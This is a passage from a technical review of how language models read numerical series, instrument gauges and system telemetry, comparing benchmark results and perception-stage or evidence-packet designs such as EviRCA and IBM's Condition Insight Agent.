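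Accuracy was about 50–57% on series of six values and near chance, at 20–35%, on long series. In most models, accuracy fell as the requested time moved further from the start. Plots made the short lookups easier. GPT-5.1 scored 58.7% from a plot and 46.7% from text. Each figure is based on 75 questions, so the margin of error is about 11 points.

The scores exaggerate the weakness because Zhou and colleagues had removed every question that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, answered correctly. Models were also much better at reporting a value when they did not have to say when it occurred. When GPT-4o stated a maximum in its captions, it was within 5% of the true value 99.8% of the time.

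The model would not have needed to count if the prompt for T1 had paired each reading with its time ("14:25, 188.8"). It could have copied the time, just as it copied the value.

MMTS-Bench, which has 2,424 questions, shows a similar weakness with stretches of a series. Yin and colleagues asked for numerical answers and accepted anything within 10% of the correct value. Given the series as text, GPT-4o correctly answered 43% of the questions about a whole series but only 13% of those about a local part. Kimi K2, an open model, scored 45% and 19%. Given a plot instead, GPT-4o scored 31% on both types of question. With the text and the plot together, it scored 56% on whole series and 31% on local parts.

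### Specialized models fall behind

On MMTS-Bench, general models scored higher than models built for time series. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting averaged 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 71%. Among the time-series models, ChatTS averaged 49%, below the 55% of Qwen2.5-14B, the general model it was built from. ITFormer, trained on aircraft-engine data, averaged 31%, and ChatTime did not produce valid answers.

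Yin and colleagues varied the encoder's type, depth and treatment of position, and found that none of these mattered much, while the size of the language model behind the encoder mattered far more. ChatTS outperformed text models of similar size on most of BEDTime's datasets, but models that read plots usually outperformed ChatTS there.

In October 2026, Zisling and colleagues reported a specialized model with only 8 billion parameters that scored 53.2% on TSRBench, close to GPT-5's 55.6%. The best earlier specialized model they compared scored 36.7%. The new model takes each series as both a plot, which keeps the scale, and a normalized image of overlapping windows, which makes repeating structure easier to see.

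This result is less general than it looks. The team matched its training questions to the types and formats in TSRBench, though it used none of the benchmark's own questions. Most of the gain over a version given only plots (45.2%) came from one task, predicting events, where accuracy rose from 21.7% to 84.2%. On calculation, the new model scored 35.5%, about half of GPT-5's score.

### WearableQA: 500 days of real measurements

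The series in these benchmarks are often short or synthetic. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Meta released in September, uses long records from real people. It has 4,084 questions about 200 users of wearable devices. Each record covers up to 500 days and 16 daily measures, such as resting heart rate, steps, sleep and stress, so a prompt can contain up to 8,000 readings. The prompt also includes the user's age, sex and other personal details, blood results where relevant, and figures for comparison with other users.

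About 2,700 questions require computing something from the record, such as how often a measure left its normal range or which two measures moved together most closely. The other 1,400 ask what the data imply about health, such as which risk they suggest. Every question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%. A program computed the answers from each user's measurements, and for the computational questions it also checked that the other nine options were wrong.

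The 14 models received the measurements as text and reasoned step by step before answering:

| Model | Computing from data | Interpreting for health | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 67.8% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.1% | 65.2% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.0% | 63.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.5% | 56.8% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.8% | 59.8% | 42.5% |
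| GPT-4o | 25.3% | 53.5% | 34.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 20.0% | 47.9% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.5% | 40.7% | 29.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19.0% | 40.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.0% | 39.9% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4% | 36.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.0% | 29.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.6% | 31.7% | 19.6% |

Thirteen of the 14 models did better at interpretation than at computation. A user of such a model could get sensible-sounding advice based on a miscalculated trend. General medical knowledge may explain part of the gap, since it could help a model rule out some of the answer options on health. But no model could do well without the measurements. When Lee and colleagues withheld all of them, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%.

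Meta's three Llama models scored low, so the results show no sign of favoritism toward them. The two top scorers and GPT-5.4 helped review the questions while the researchers were building the benchmark, which might have given them a slight advantage.

Another comparison tested whether models read the data or relied on what is usually true. Some pairs of measures, such as steps and calories burned through activity, are bound to move together. Others, such as resting heart rate and stress, may or may not do so in a particular person. Lee and colleagues chose pairs of both kinds that were equally closely linked in the data and asked models how strong each link was. GPT-5.4 was right for 63.2% of the predictable pairs and 15.0% of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8% and 36.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98.2% and 94.2%. There were few of the less predictable pairs, so their margins of error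 reached 16 points, but the gaps for the first two models are much wider. Those models seem to have answered largely from general knowledge, which would give wrong answers for a user whose body did not follow the usual pattern.

The format of the text hardly mattered, with GPT-5.4 scoring between 49.9% and 51.5% across four layouts. Replacing the text with a separate plot for each measure cut its score to 36.6%, the reverse of the result on BEDTime. Most of the loss was in computation, where the score fell from 45.0% to 25.9%, while interpretation fell only from 63.5% to 58.2%. This fits the pattern in TSRBench, since many of these questions depend on exact values. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code on the record raised its overall score to 71.3%.

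### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, Merrill, Tan and colleagues reported in *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* that models reasoned about time series at close to chance level. The best models now do better. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 857 questions about heart recordings, other hospital signals, share prices and weather, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o averaged 44.0% and GPT-5 averaged 51.5%. Their software discarded types of question on which weaker models beat stronger ones, so the test was somewhat biased toward showing progress.

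WearableQA also reports higher scores for newer models, with larger gains. GPT-5.4 scored 16.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Accuracy on the computational questions rose from 47.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 75.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning before answering accounts for some of the improvement. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by as much as 27 points on questions about a single measure, but raised most open models' scores by only a few points. Small models from 2024, such as Llama 3.2 3B, still score close to chance on the computational questions.

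The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and may read data even better. Progress so far has varied by type of question, even within a single model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of the questions about how often a measure left its normal range, but only 35.9% of those about how long it took to recover.

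## Does a separate perception stage give the model a truer picture?

The devices in WearableQA delivered their measurements as numbers. Many older instruments in industrial plants, such as pressure gauges with needles, have no digital output, so a person has to read them or a robot has to photograph them. Engineers can give the photograph to a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images), which reads the needle and answers the operator's question. Or they can add a perception stage, in which a separate program reads the gauge and sends a value such as "6.3 bar" to the language model, which reasons only about that number.

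A separate perception stage is easier to check, because engineers can test it alone on gauges with known readings and store its output with the photograph. But it passes on only what its designers chose to report. If it reports only "6.3 bar", it leaves out details such as cracked glass or oil dripping below the gauge, which a model given the whole photograph might mention.

### From a needle to a number

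Suppose a round gauge on the pipe into tank T1 runs from 0 to 10 bar, and its scale covers 270 degrees. A gauge reader typically works in five steps:

1. It finds the dial in the photograph and crops the image.
2. It corrects the perspective, because a round dial looks oval from the side.
3. It locates the needle and the scale marks, and reads the printed numbers.
4. It computes how far along the scale the needle lies.
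5. It attaches the unit printed on the dial.

The calculation is simple:

reading = lowest value + (needle angle / scale angle) × (highest value − lowest value)

If a gauge's scale runs from 0 to 10 bar over 270 degrees and the needle is 171 degrees past zero, the reading is 171/270 × 10, or about 6.3 bar. Misplacing the needle by three degrees changes this by only 0.1 bar, but misreading the "10" at the end of the scale as "16" changes it to 10.1 bar. If the dial also has a psi scale, reporting the 6.3 bar reading as 6.3 psi gives about a fifteenth of the true pressure.

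Specialized gauge-reading systems can be very accurate. *DialBench* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes several that use one neural network to find the dial and others to outline the needle and read the numbers. One of these, by Liu and Shi, had errors of 0.039% of full scale in the laboratory and 0.733% in real settings. The error in real settings would be about 0.07 bar on T1's gauge.

This accuracy does not carry over to unfamiliar instruments. In *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed that two published gauge readers worked on their original test images, then ran them on new photographs of dials. The better one gave the right value and unit for 8.5% of the photographs. The readers sometimes missed the gauge altogether and sometimes misread the numbers or lost the pointer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special preparation, was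 right for about 30%. A plant with a few known types of gauge could still tune a specialized reader to them, but a robot that visits many sites would need something more adaptable.

### How general models misread instruments

The new photographs came from MeasureBench, a benchmark that Lin, Liu and colleagues built at the Chinese research institute BAAI. It has 2,442 questions, about half on real photographs and half on computer-generated images. The real ones show 26 kinds of instrument, from rulers and clocks to water meters. Because nobody can read a needle exactly, the annotators recorded a range of acceptable values for each reading. The team tested 18 models from 2025. These are some of the results on real photographs:

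| Model | All | Dials | Digital displays | Linear scales | Several displays combined | Unit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 31.5% | 80.2% | 21.9% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.6% | 23.5% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 22.0% | 20.8% | 70.8% | 16.9% | 2.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 18.3% | 66.7% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14.3% | 14.8% | 38.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 94.5% |

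The models nearly always got the unit right and usually used the right method to read the instrument. Their errors were in small details, such as placing a needle one mark too far to the left and reporting 4.4 amperes instead of 4.5. Step-by-step reading instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.1. Longer reasoning made little difference, and some models did worse with it.

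Some wrong readings came from defaulting to certain values. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered "10:10", the time that watch advertisements usually show, for 73% of the real clock photographs, and a smaller model in the same family tended to answer in multiples of ten. Models could also reach a correct reading through faulty steps. For one measuring cylinder, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the spacing of the marks and then made a second error that happened to cancel the first.

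Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *State Beyond Appearance* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used generated images of clocks and gauges, so the camera angle and lighting could change without moving the needle. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 13.8% of gauges exactly in clean images and 8.7% when both the angle and the lighting changed. MeasureBench accepts a range of readings, so its scores are not comparable with these. *Tiny Scales, Great Challenges* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 6,574 questions about scales in photographs. The best model scored 42.6% and people scored 97.4%.

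Training aimed at perception helps even without a separate perception stage. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, starting with the part that processes images. They showed it sets of three pictures, two with the same reading under different conditions and one with a different reading, and trained it to represent the matching pair as similar. Later stages taught it to work out the reading step by step and rewarded it for answers close to the correct one. Its accuracy on MeasureBench's real dials rose from 12.0% to 28.5%, almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

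### Zooming, pointing and calculating

In April 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that performs the steps of a gauge reader itself. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes how the model zooms in on the instrument, marks points on the image, and runs code to work out proportions and intervals. On T1's gauge, it might mark the center of the dial, the tip of the needle and both ends of the scale, then use code to compute 171/270. The model still has to place the points correctly, but it no longer has to estimate the proportion by eye.

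Graesser and Xu give these success rates for reading instruments:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, zooming and running code | 93% |
| The same model without those tools | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the previous version | 23% |

Zooming and code cut ER 1.6's error rate from 14% to 7%, but training probably contributed more. According to Google DeepMind's model card (2026), the company built ER 1.6 from Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the new model scored 19 points higher than Flash even without these tools.

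Google got these figures from its own test, and in its announcement it does not state how many images it used or how close a reading had to be to count as correct. The test must be easier than Hu and colleagues', or its scoring more lenient, because even Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 67%. Google also has a commercial partner for this feature, Boston Dynamics, which has added the model to the inspection software for its Spot robot. At a 93% success rate, a robot that read 200 gauges on a round would still misread about 14.

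A successor followed in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it was more accurate than the comparison models in a test on ten types of instrument, including rulers and liquid thermometers.

### When the needle moves

A photograph is enough for a pressure that changes slowly, but to follow a pump starting up, a model has to read the gauge repeatedly and notice each change. Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Motion* with 54 videos of three instruments: a round dial, a linear depth gauge, and a gauge with a Vernier scale (a second, sliding scale for finer readings). A testing machine moved each instrument at a set speed so that the reading rose, fell, or rose and then fell. Each video included a digital clock, and the models received five frames per second.

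A model passed if its average error was within 5% of the measurement range and its readings had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true values. The two criteria catch different failures. Suppose a needle climbs steadily from 0 to 100 in ten seconds, and a model updates its reading only every two seconds. Its readings have a correlation of about 0.98 with the true values, but its average error is about 9% of the range. If the needle instead moves by only 4% of the range and the model repeats its first reading throughout, the error is small, but the readings do not follow the movement.

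Fu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four failed in every configuration, except that GPT-5.4 passed when the depth gauge was simply opening or closing. In one video of the dial, all four read the starting value correctly, but only GPT-5.4 followed the needle. Gemini 3 Pro kept reporting the same value, and Gemini 3 Flash followed the movement too slowly. Other results showed the staircase pattern. Gemini 3 Flash failed all ten runs of one configuration, with an average error of about 14%.

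The researchers suspect that the models examine only a few snapshots from a video and repeat the last reading in between. The models received frames that did contain the movement, and they could read the clock almost perfectly.

The size of the movement may matter too. In the slowest depth gauge videos, the indicator moved half a division per second, or a tenth of a division between frames. The models in MeasureBench often misread an instrument by a whole division. That error might be tolerable in a single photograph, but it is ten times the change a model must detect between frames.

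The lighting was good and the view was clear, so a factory could be harder. There was only one instrument of each type, and the models are older than the best ones of late 2026. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) built from Gemini 3.5 Flash, can watch continuous video. Hansen and Xu report that it found the moment of a critical event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy, but was only 57.4% accurate at judging which fifth of a task a robot had reached. Neither test requires following a needle along a scale.

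Fu and colleagues recommend using conventional image processing to track the needle and the vision-language model to identify the instrument and help set up the reader. Ordinary code would then flag impossible readings, such as a jump in T1's level that its pump could not have caused. These steps would not help if the needle were stuck.

### A sensor model for a health assistant

A perception stage can also work on signals. Google's SensorFM is a neural network that turns minute-by-minute data from watches and fitness bands into a compact representation, which smaller programs use to estimate conditions such as high blood pressure. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes training SensorFM on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million people, then testing whether the estimates improved a language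 model's advice.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote health summaries for 31 real people from three sets of input. The first set contained only demographic details and daily figures from the person's device. The second added SensorFM's estimates, and the third replaced those estimates with the person's actual health conditions. Four clinicians, who did not know which input had produced each summary, gave a total of 1,860 ratings for relevance, personalization, justifiability, use of context and potential for harm.

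The summaries with SensorFM's estimates scored significantly higher than those without them on all five criteria. They did not differ significantly from the summaries that used the actual conditions (p = 0.396).

None of the five criteria directly measured whether a summary was true, so that second result does not mean the estimates were as good as the facts. If SensorFM wrongly inferred high blood pressure, Gemini could still write a relevant, personal and well-argued summary about it. Narayanswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are imperfect and intend them for screening rather than diagnosis. SensorFM did no better than a model that used only demographic details on six of the 30 health measures for which they compared the two.

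The experiment also did not compare SensorFM with a language model reading the raw signals, because software had already reduced the data to daily figures in all three conditions. It shows that extra inferences can improve an assistant's advice, as judged by clinicians. It is still unknown how often those inferences led the assistant to say something false.

### A correct list, and objects that are not on it

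A language model can add things that aren't in its input even when the perception stage is perfect. For example, an operator might ask whether T1's standby pump has started when the plant's records list only one pump. The records are correct, but the model could still answer as if the standby pump existed.

*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with simulated household robots. The model received a task and a list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current and possible states. It had to write goals such as "the washing machine is on" or "the soap is in the washing machine", which other software would turn into movements. The researchers used prompts from an existing benchmark to create 2,574 new ones with four kinds of mismatch between the task and the list, then gave the new prompts to 12 models.

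The table shows the percentage of objects in a model's goals that were not in the scene, for the more complex of two simulated environments, VirtualHome:

| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no added mismatch | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Task mentions an extra, absent object | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 12.8% | 25.6% |
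| List omits an object the task needs | 2.2% | 16.6% | 7.6% | 22.8% | 20.4% |
| List uses synonyms for the objects | 3.0% | 31.0% | 22.6% | 8.0% | 17.0% |
| List comes from an unrelated scene | 6.0% | 14.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 38.5% |

The synonym errors are less serious than they look, because a model that writes "bucket" when the list contains "pail" has identified the right object, although software that looks up objects by name may still fail. In the unrelated scenes, the model should have declined to plan. Instead, GPT-4o mentioned 61% of the missing objects that the researchers checked for, and even Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned 20%. In BEHAVIOR, the simpler environment, Gemini and Claude mentioned none of them.

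More reasoning did not reliably help. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, 36.0% of the objects in its goals were absent from the unrelated VirtualHome scenes, compared with 18.4% when it did not. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may refuse impossible tasks more readily.

Telling a model exactly which objects it had invented worked better than general feedback. Llama 3 8B mentioned 66% of the missing objects in unrelated scenes before feedback, 59% after general feedback and 25% after specific feedback.

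The researchers also compared ways of describing the scene to three small vision-language models, using tasks that mentioned an absent object. Gemma 3 12B included that object 37% of the time when it had only an image, 33% when it had only the list, and 24% when it had both. The ranking was the same for the other two models, which suggests it is better to give a model both the photograph and the perception stage's output.

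Some failures involved no invented objects. When a task called for a washing machine and the scene had only a shower, one model set the goal of turning on the shower. Another correctly noted that there was no cat to pick up, then told the robot to pick up some clothes.

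## Does it help to compute the evidence before the model sees it?

A perception stage turns a photograph into a reading. Most industrial plants and computer systems already produce readings, far more than a language model can read reliably. Ordinary code can search these readings for anything unusual and write what it finds into an evidence packet, which the model receives instead of the raw data.

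For tank T1's eight readings between 14:00 and 14:35, the packet might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Latest level | 187.5 cm at 14:35 |
| Highest level | 188.8 cm at 14:25 |
| High alarm | 190 cm |
| Smallest margin below the alarm | 1.2 cm |
| Change since the highest level | −1.3 cm in 10 minutes |

The model no longer has to count intervals, so it can copy 14:25 instead of miscounting and writing 14:30. Engineers can also test the code that did the counting. But the packet contains only what they thought to include. If it gave only the average level, 186.3 cm, the model would have no data showing that the water had come within 1.2 cm of the alarm.

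### How EviRCA builds its evidence cards

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) applies this idea to the 335 failures in OpenRCA. Its code starts with a full day of telemetry and computes a baseline for every metric of every component, which shows how that metric normally behaves. It then sorts the metrics by the shape of their daily values, because a test that suits one shape gives false results on another:

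| Shape | Daily values | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Almost no change | None; the code discards the metric |
| Saturated | Always near the top of the range | None; the code flags the metric and relies on other evidence |
| Low-baseline | Near zero, with occasional spikes | The rise must be large in absolute terms as well as relative to the baseline |
| Normal | Steady variation within a band | The metric must leave the band and stay outside it |

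A metric that rises from 0.01% to 0.05% has increased fivefold, but the change may be harmless. The absolute test for low-baseline metrics prevents the code from reporting such a rise as a fault. The code also ignores brief spikes for every shape it tests.

Other detectors search the traces for failed or slow calls and the logs for bursts of messages that suggest a fault. The code records each anomaly on an evidence card, which lists the component, the kind of resource affected, the start time, the supporting measurements and the possible causes. The possible causes come from a configuration file that engineers write for each system. This file also describes the telemetry's format and lists the server that each pod (a running copy of a service) runs on.

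The code uses that layout to group the cards. A faulty server may slow down every pod on it while showing no symptoms itself, so the code adds a card for the server when several of its pods slow down together. When the pods of one service share an anomaly, the code replaces their cards with one for the service. If nothing in the window crosses a threshold, the code forwards the weaker leads that came closest and keeps them separate from ordinary cards.

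One case from the telecom system asks why something failed between 04:00 and 04:30. The code produced six cards, including one for a pod called docker_006. This is a reconstruction of that card, in which the start time and the possible reasons are assumptions that fit the published case:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Component | docker_006 |
| Kind of evidence | Slow calls, from the traces |
| Start | 04:19 |
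| Measurement | Latency ratio of 3.9, the highest in the window |
| Level | Pod, because docker_002 on the same server is healthy |
| Possible reasons | CPU fault, network delay |

The model then investigates with eight tools. Seven retrieve information, such as the cards, the map of calls between services, or a measure of how well the whole system is serving its users, and the eighth submits the answer. In this case, service to users worsened at 04:19, so the model ruled out two databases whose connections had spiked between 04:01 and 04:03. It found that docker_006's CPU load had been abnormally high since 04:19 while its neighbor's had not, and correctly answered that the pod had a CPU fault.

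The model starts from the cards, but it can also use one tool that returns a thinned-out series for any metric it requests and another that returns sample lines from the logs. Wang and colleagues' statement that the model never reads raw telemetry is therefore not quite right.

### Three times as many correct diagnoses

Wang and colleagues compared EviRCA with two other methods using the same two language models. One was the original OpenRCA agent, which writes code to explore the telemetry. The other, oracle sampling, gives the model samples from metrics that engineers have already chosen as useful for diagnosis. The table shows the percentage of cases each one solved:

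| Method | Model | Bank | Telecom | Online market | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviRCA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 62.7% | 29.7% | 43.9% |
| EviRCA | Qwen3.7-Plus | 47.8% | 56.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| OpenRCA agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| OpenRCA agent | Qwen3.7-Plus | 22.1% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Oracle sampling | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.5% | 19.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
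| Oracle sampling | Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.6% | 29.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, EviRCA used between 48,000 and 102,000 tokens per case, while the OpenRCA agent used between 1.2 and 1.5 million, or 15 to 26 times as many. EviRCA also finished 3 to 20 times faster.

EviRCA's overall score is close to that of RCAFlow, which relies on written fault-handling rules. A stronger model might also narrow the gap without EviRCA. One benchmark aggregator lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on the test that Xu and colleagues built, but it doesn't list the model's setup.

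EviRCA differs from the OpenRCA agent in more than its cards. It also has a map of each system, a list linking resources to possible reasons, and advice on how to weigh evidence, and it takes the time in each answer from a card rather than from the model. When parts were removed one at a time, the telecom score fell from 62.7% to 17.6% without the traces and to 25.4% without the grouping step. On the other two systems, no single removal lowered the score by more than four points.

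Gopal and Krishnan also computed the anomalies in advance, but saw only a small gain. GPT-5.2 solved 79 of the 335 cases from these anomalies, while the OpenRCA agent, using the same model on the raw telemetry, solved 74. However, their instructions included the rule about the earliest anomaly that made diagnoses worse. When they replaced their five-step procedure with a simple request for a diagnosis, GPT-5.2 solved 41 of the 148 online-market cases, up from 23. The OpenRCA agent solved 21. They ran almost every version only once, and the gain from dropping the procedure was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The results suggest that precomputed evidence helps, but that bad instructions can cancel the benefit.

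### When the packet itself misleads

A packet is only as good as the code's idea of what is normal. Many detectors measure how unusual a value is with a z-score:

z = |value − mean| / standard deviation

They flag any z-score above 3. Suppose T1's level normally rises from 170 to 188 cm and falls back every hour as its pump switches on and off. If the code computes its baseline from five minutes in which the level rose from 170 to 173 cm, the mean is 171.5 cm and the standard deviation is about 0.9 cm. When the level then reaches 180 cm during a normal rise, z is above 9. With a baseline covering the whole day, the mean is 179 cm, the standard deviation is about 5.2 cm, and z for the same reading is only 0.2.

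Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis*, found this mistake in OpsAgent, an earlier system that also summarizes anomalies for a model. On the OpenRCA bank, one server's Java memory use rises and falls every five minutes as the software clears out unused data. OpsAgent's five-minute baseline missed part of this cycle, so it flagged the memory as abnormal in 97% of fault-free windows. A baseline drawn from all the fault-free data reduced this to 4%. OpsAgent also searches the logs for words such as "failure", which appears in a routine message about clearing memory, so it flagged those logs in 82–87% of fault-free windows.

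These false alarms made the real evidence hard to find. OpsAgent's packet included the faulty component for 99% of the bank's incident windows, but that component had the highest anomaly score in only 8%. With such packets, strong models solved few of the OpenRCA cases (10.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 10.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol).

Lee and colleagues then rebuilt the packet using the longer baseline, listing the rarest anomalies first and stating beside each metric or log anomaly how often it occurs when nothing is wrong. Averaged over the three systems, the small model Qwen3-4B, with no training, solved about 4% of cases with the old packets and 20% with the new ones. That is nearly twice what the two much larger models scored with the old packets, although the sets of cases may have differed.

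A good baseline is easier to build on the benchmark than in practice. EviRCA's full-day baseline and Lee and colleagues' fault-free data both include hours after the failure, which a live system would not have. A live system could instead use data from earlier days, if it had enough and normal behavior had not changed. When Lee and colleagues cut the bank's history to 1.7 hours, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, but with half a day of history the average drop across the systems was at most 3.4 points.

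### Choosing among the cards

With the search largely done, most of EviRCA's remaining errors came from judging the evidence. In failures with a single fault, the true component was missing from the evidence only 22.5% of the time. In 35% of them, the model blamed a component that was affected by the fault and had a stronger anomaly than the component that caused it. In another 21%, it chose the wrong reason, and in 14% it misunderstood how the fault had spread. Of the cases that at least one of the two models got wrong, both got 81–86% wrong. Some of these cases may be impossible to settle from the evidence.

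Lee and colleagues saw similar errors when they studied 640 of Qwen3-4B's diagnoses from the old packets. The model always examined several components and how they depended on each other. But it justified 76% of its diagnoses by a large anomaly score, and 68% contradicted its own analysis of how the fault had spread. In 66%, it attributed one component's measurement to another, so computing a number correctly does not ensure that the model will attach it to the right component. Claude Opus 5 classified these errors, and the researchers reviewed its judgments.

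Even the better packets did not prevent this. In one incident, a faulty server had slowed down a service. In the packet, the website front end's response time was 0.8 times its usual value, which is faster than normal. Qwen3-4B treated this as a slowdown and chose the front end as the cause. It mentioned the faulty server in its reasoning in seven of eight attempts but chose it in only one. Lee and colleagues trained the model on pairs of its own answers that began with the same analysis but ended in different diagnoses, rewarding the more accurate one. The model then chose the right server in all eight attempts, and its average score on the three OpenRCA systems rose from 20% to 33%.

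The language model is still useful. In the audit by Hu and colleagues, diagnostic methods without a language model gave fully correct answers to between 0% and 15.7% of the questions on each OpenRCA system.

### IBM's Condition Insight Agent

O'Donncha and colleagues describe IBM's maintenance system, the Condition Insight Agent, which builds its packets from office records as well as measurements. Each packet covers a machine's details, work orders, meter readings, alerts, health scores and known failure modes. The failure modes come from failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part can fail and what to do about it. Technicians describe faults in their own words, so the software converts their notes and the listed failure modes into vectors to match them by meaning.

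The code checks gauges, such as temperature, for readings far from the average and for sudden changes. For counters, it checks the increase from one reading to the next. Suppose a pump's daily hour counter shows 1,200, 1,220, 1,241, 1,241, 1,241 and 15. The increases are 20, 21, 0, 0 and −1,226. The packet would report that the pump stood idle for two days and that someone then reset or replaced the counter. A model given only the first and last readings might infer that the pump had run backwards. According to the paper, the model receives no raw series, although the paper's outline of the packet includes a field for meter values.

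The model writes up to seven insights and seven recommendations, and classifies the machine as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A verifier made of ordinary code assigns one of the same three labels using written rules, which cover factors such as overdue work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and unusual meter readings. Developers use mismatches between the two labels to find errors and improve the prompt. In the product, the system also revises or withholds conclusions that fail its checks. The comparison with the rules covers only the label, so it could miss a false sentence about a bearing if the label was right.

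IBM ran the system on about 1,500 machines and other assets of 16 kinds. It labeled a substantial portion of them "Not Enough Data", which is better than guessing. Maintenance staff sometimes overruled it, mostly because they knew about local conditions or planned changes. O'Donncha and colleagues do not report how often its labels were right.

They did test what each part of the design contributes. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the reports, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged them. The basic prompt simply asked for an assessment, while the constrained prompt spelled out the rules for choosing a label and writing each insight:

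| Input | Prompt | Unsupported claim rate | Specific statements | Agreement with the rules | Insights per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Basic | 0.214 | 20% | 68% | 5.0 |
| Packet: work orders and machine details only | Basic | 0.007 | 64% | 68% | 4.9 |
| Full packet | Basic | 0.003 | 66% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Packet: work orders and machine details only | Constrained | 0.002 | 68% | 89% | 3.2 |
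| Full packet | Constrained | 0.008 | 71% | 91% | 3.3 |

About one statement in five was unsupported when the model was given raw records, compared with about one in 330 when it was given the full packet and the same prompt. The packet had little effect on agreement between the labels and the rules, which rose only from 68% to 70%. The constrained prompt raised it to 91%.

### What the figure of 0.214 measures

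The comparison was probably unfair to the raw records. According to the paper's appendix, the judge received the report, the model's instructions and the evidence packet, and had to mark any claim that the packet did not support. The appendix describes no other judge prompt for reports written from raw records, so the judge seems to have checked those reports against a packet that the model had never seen.

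Suppose a technician's note says that a pump's seal has leaked since March, and the packet condenses it to "seal: one corrective work order". A model given the raw note could correctly report a leak since March, but the judge would count this as unsupported. The score for specific statements has the same problem, because the judge gives full marks only for details it can find in the packet.

A second language model, GPT-4.1, also rated the packets higher than the raw records. But it followed the same instructions, so it would have made the same mistake. O'Donncha and colleagues added the raw-record test after their March 2026 preprint, which compared only different packets and prompts.

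The scoring also makes the packets look better than they may be. The judge rated each statement from 1 to 3 for factual support, and only a 1 counted as unsupported. A statement that was partly supported but went beyond the data received a 2, so it did not raise the unsupported rate of 0.003. Hardly any statements were wholly unsupported, but some of the others may have contained invented details.

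Packets probably reduce invention, since models often misread raw data, but the seventyfold difference is likely exaggerated. A fairer test would have people check a sample of both kinds of report against the original records.

Agreement can be measured without a language model as judge, but it rose to 91% simply because the constrained prompt contains the same rules that the verifier applies. The result shows that the model usually follows written rules, but it doesn't establish whether those rules correctly identify machines that need attention.

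### PRO-AID: physics first, then language

The code in EviRCA and IBM's system mostly assumes the readings are correct. PRO-AID, a tool from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, can also find a faulty sensor, because it uses the laws of physics to check readings against each other. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) connected PRO-AID to GPT-4 and tried it on equipment that purifies liquid sodium, a coolant for some nuclear reactors.

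The equipment includes a heat exchanger, in which hot sodium warms cooler sodium. Leaving aside losses, the heat that one side gives up must equal the heat that the other side gains. PRO-AID checks relations of this kind by computing a residual, the difference between the two sides of an equation:

residual = hot flow × (hot inlet − hot outlet) − cold flow × (cold outlet − cold inlet)

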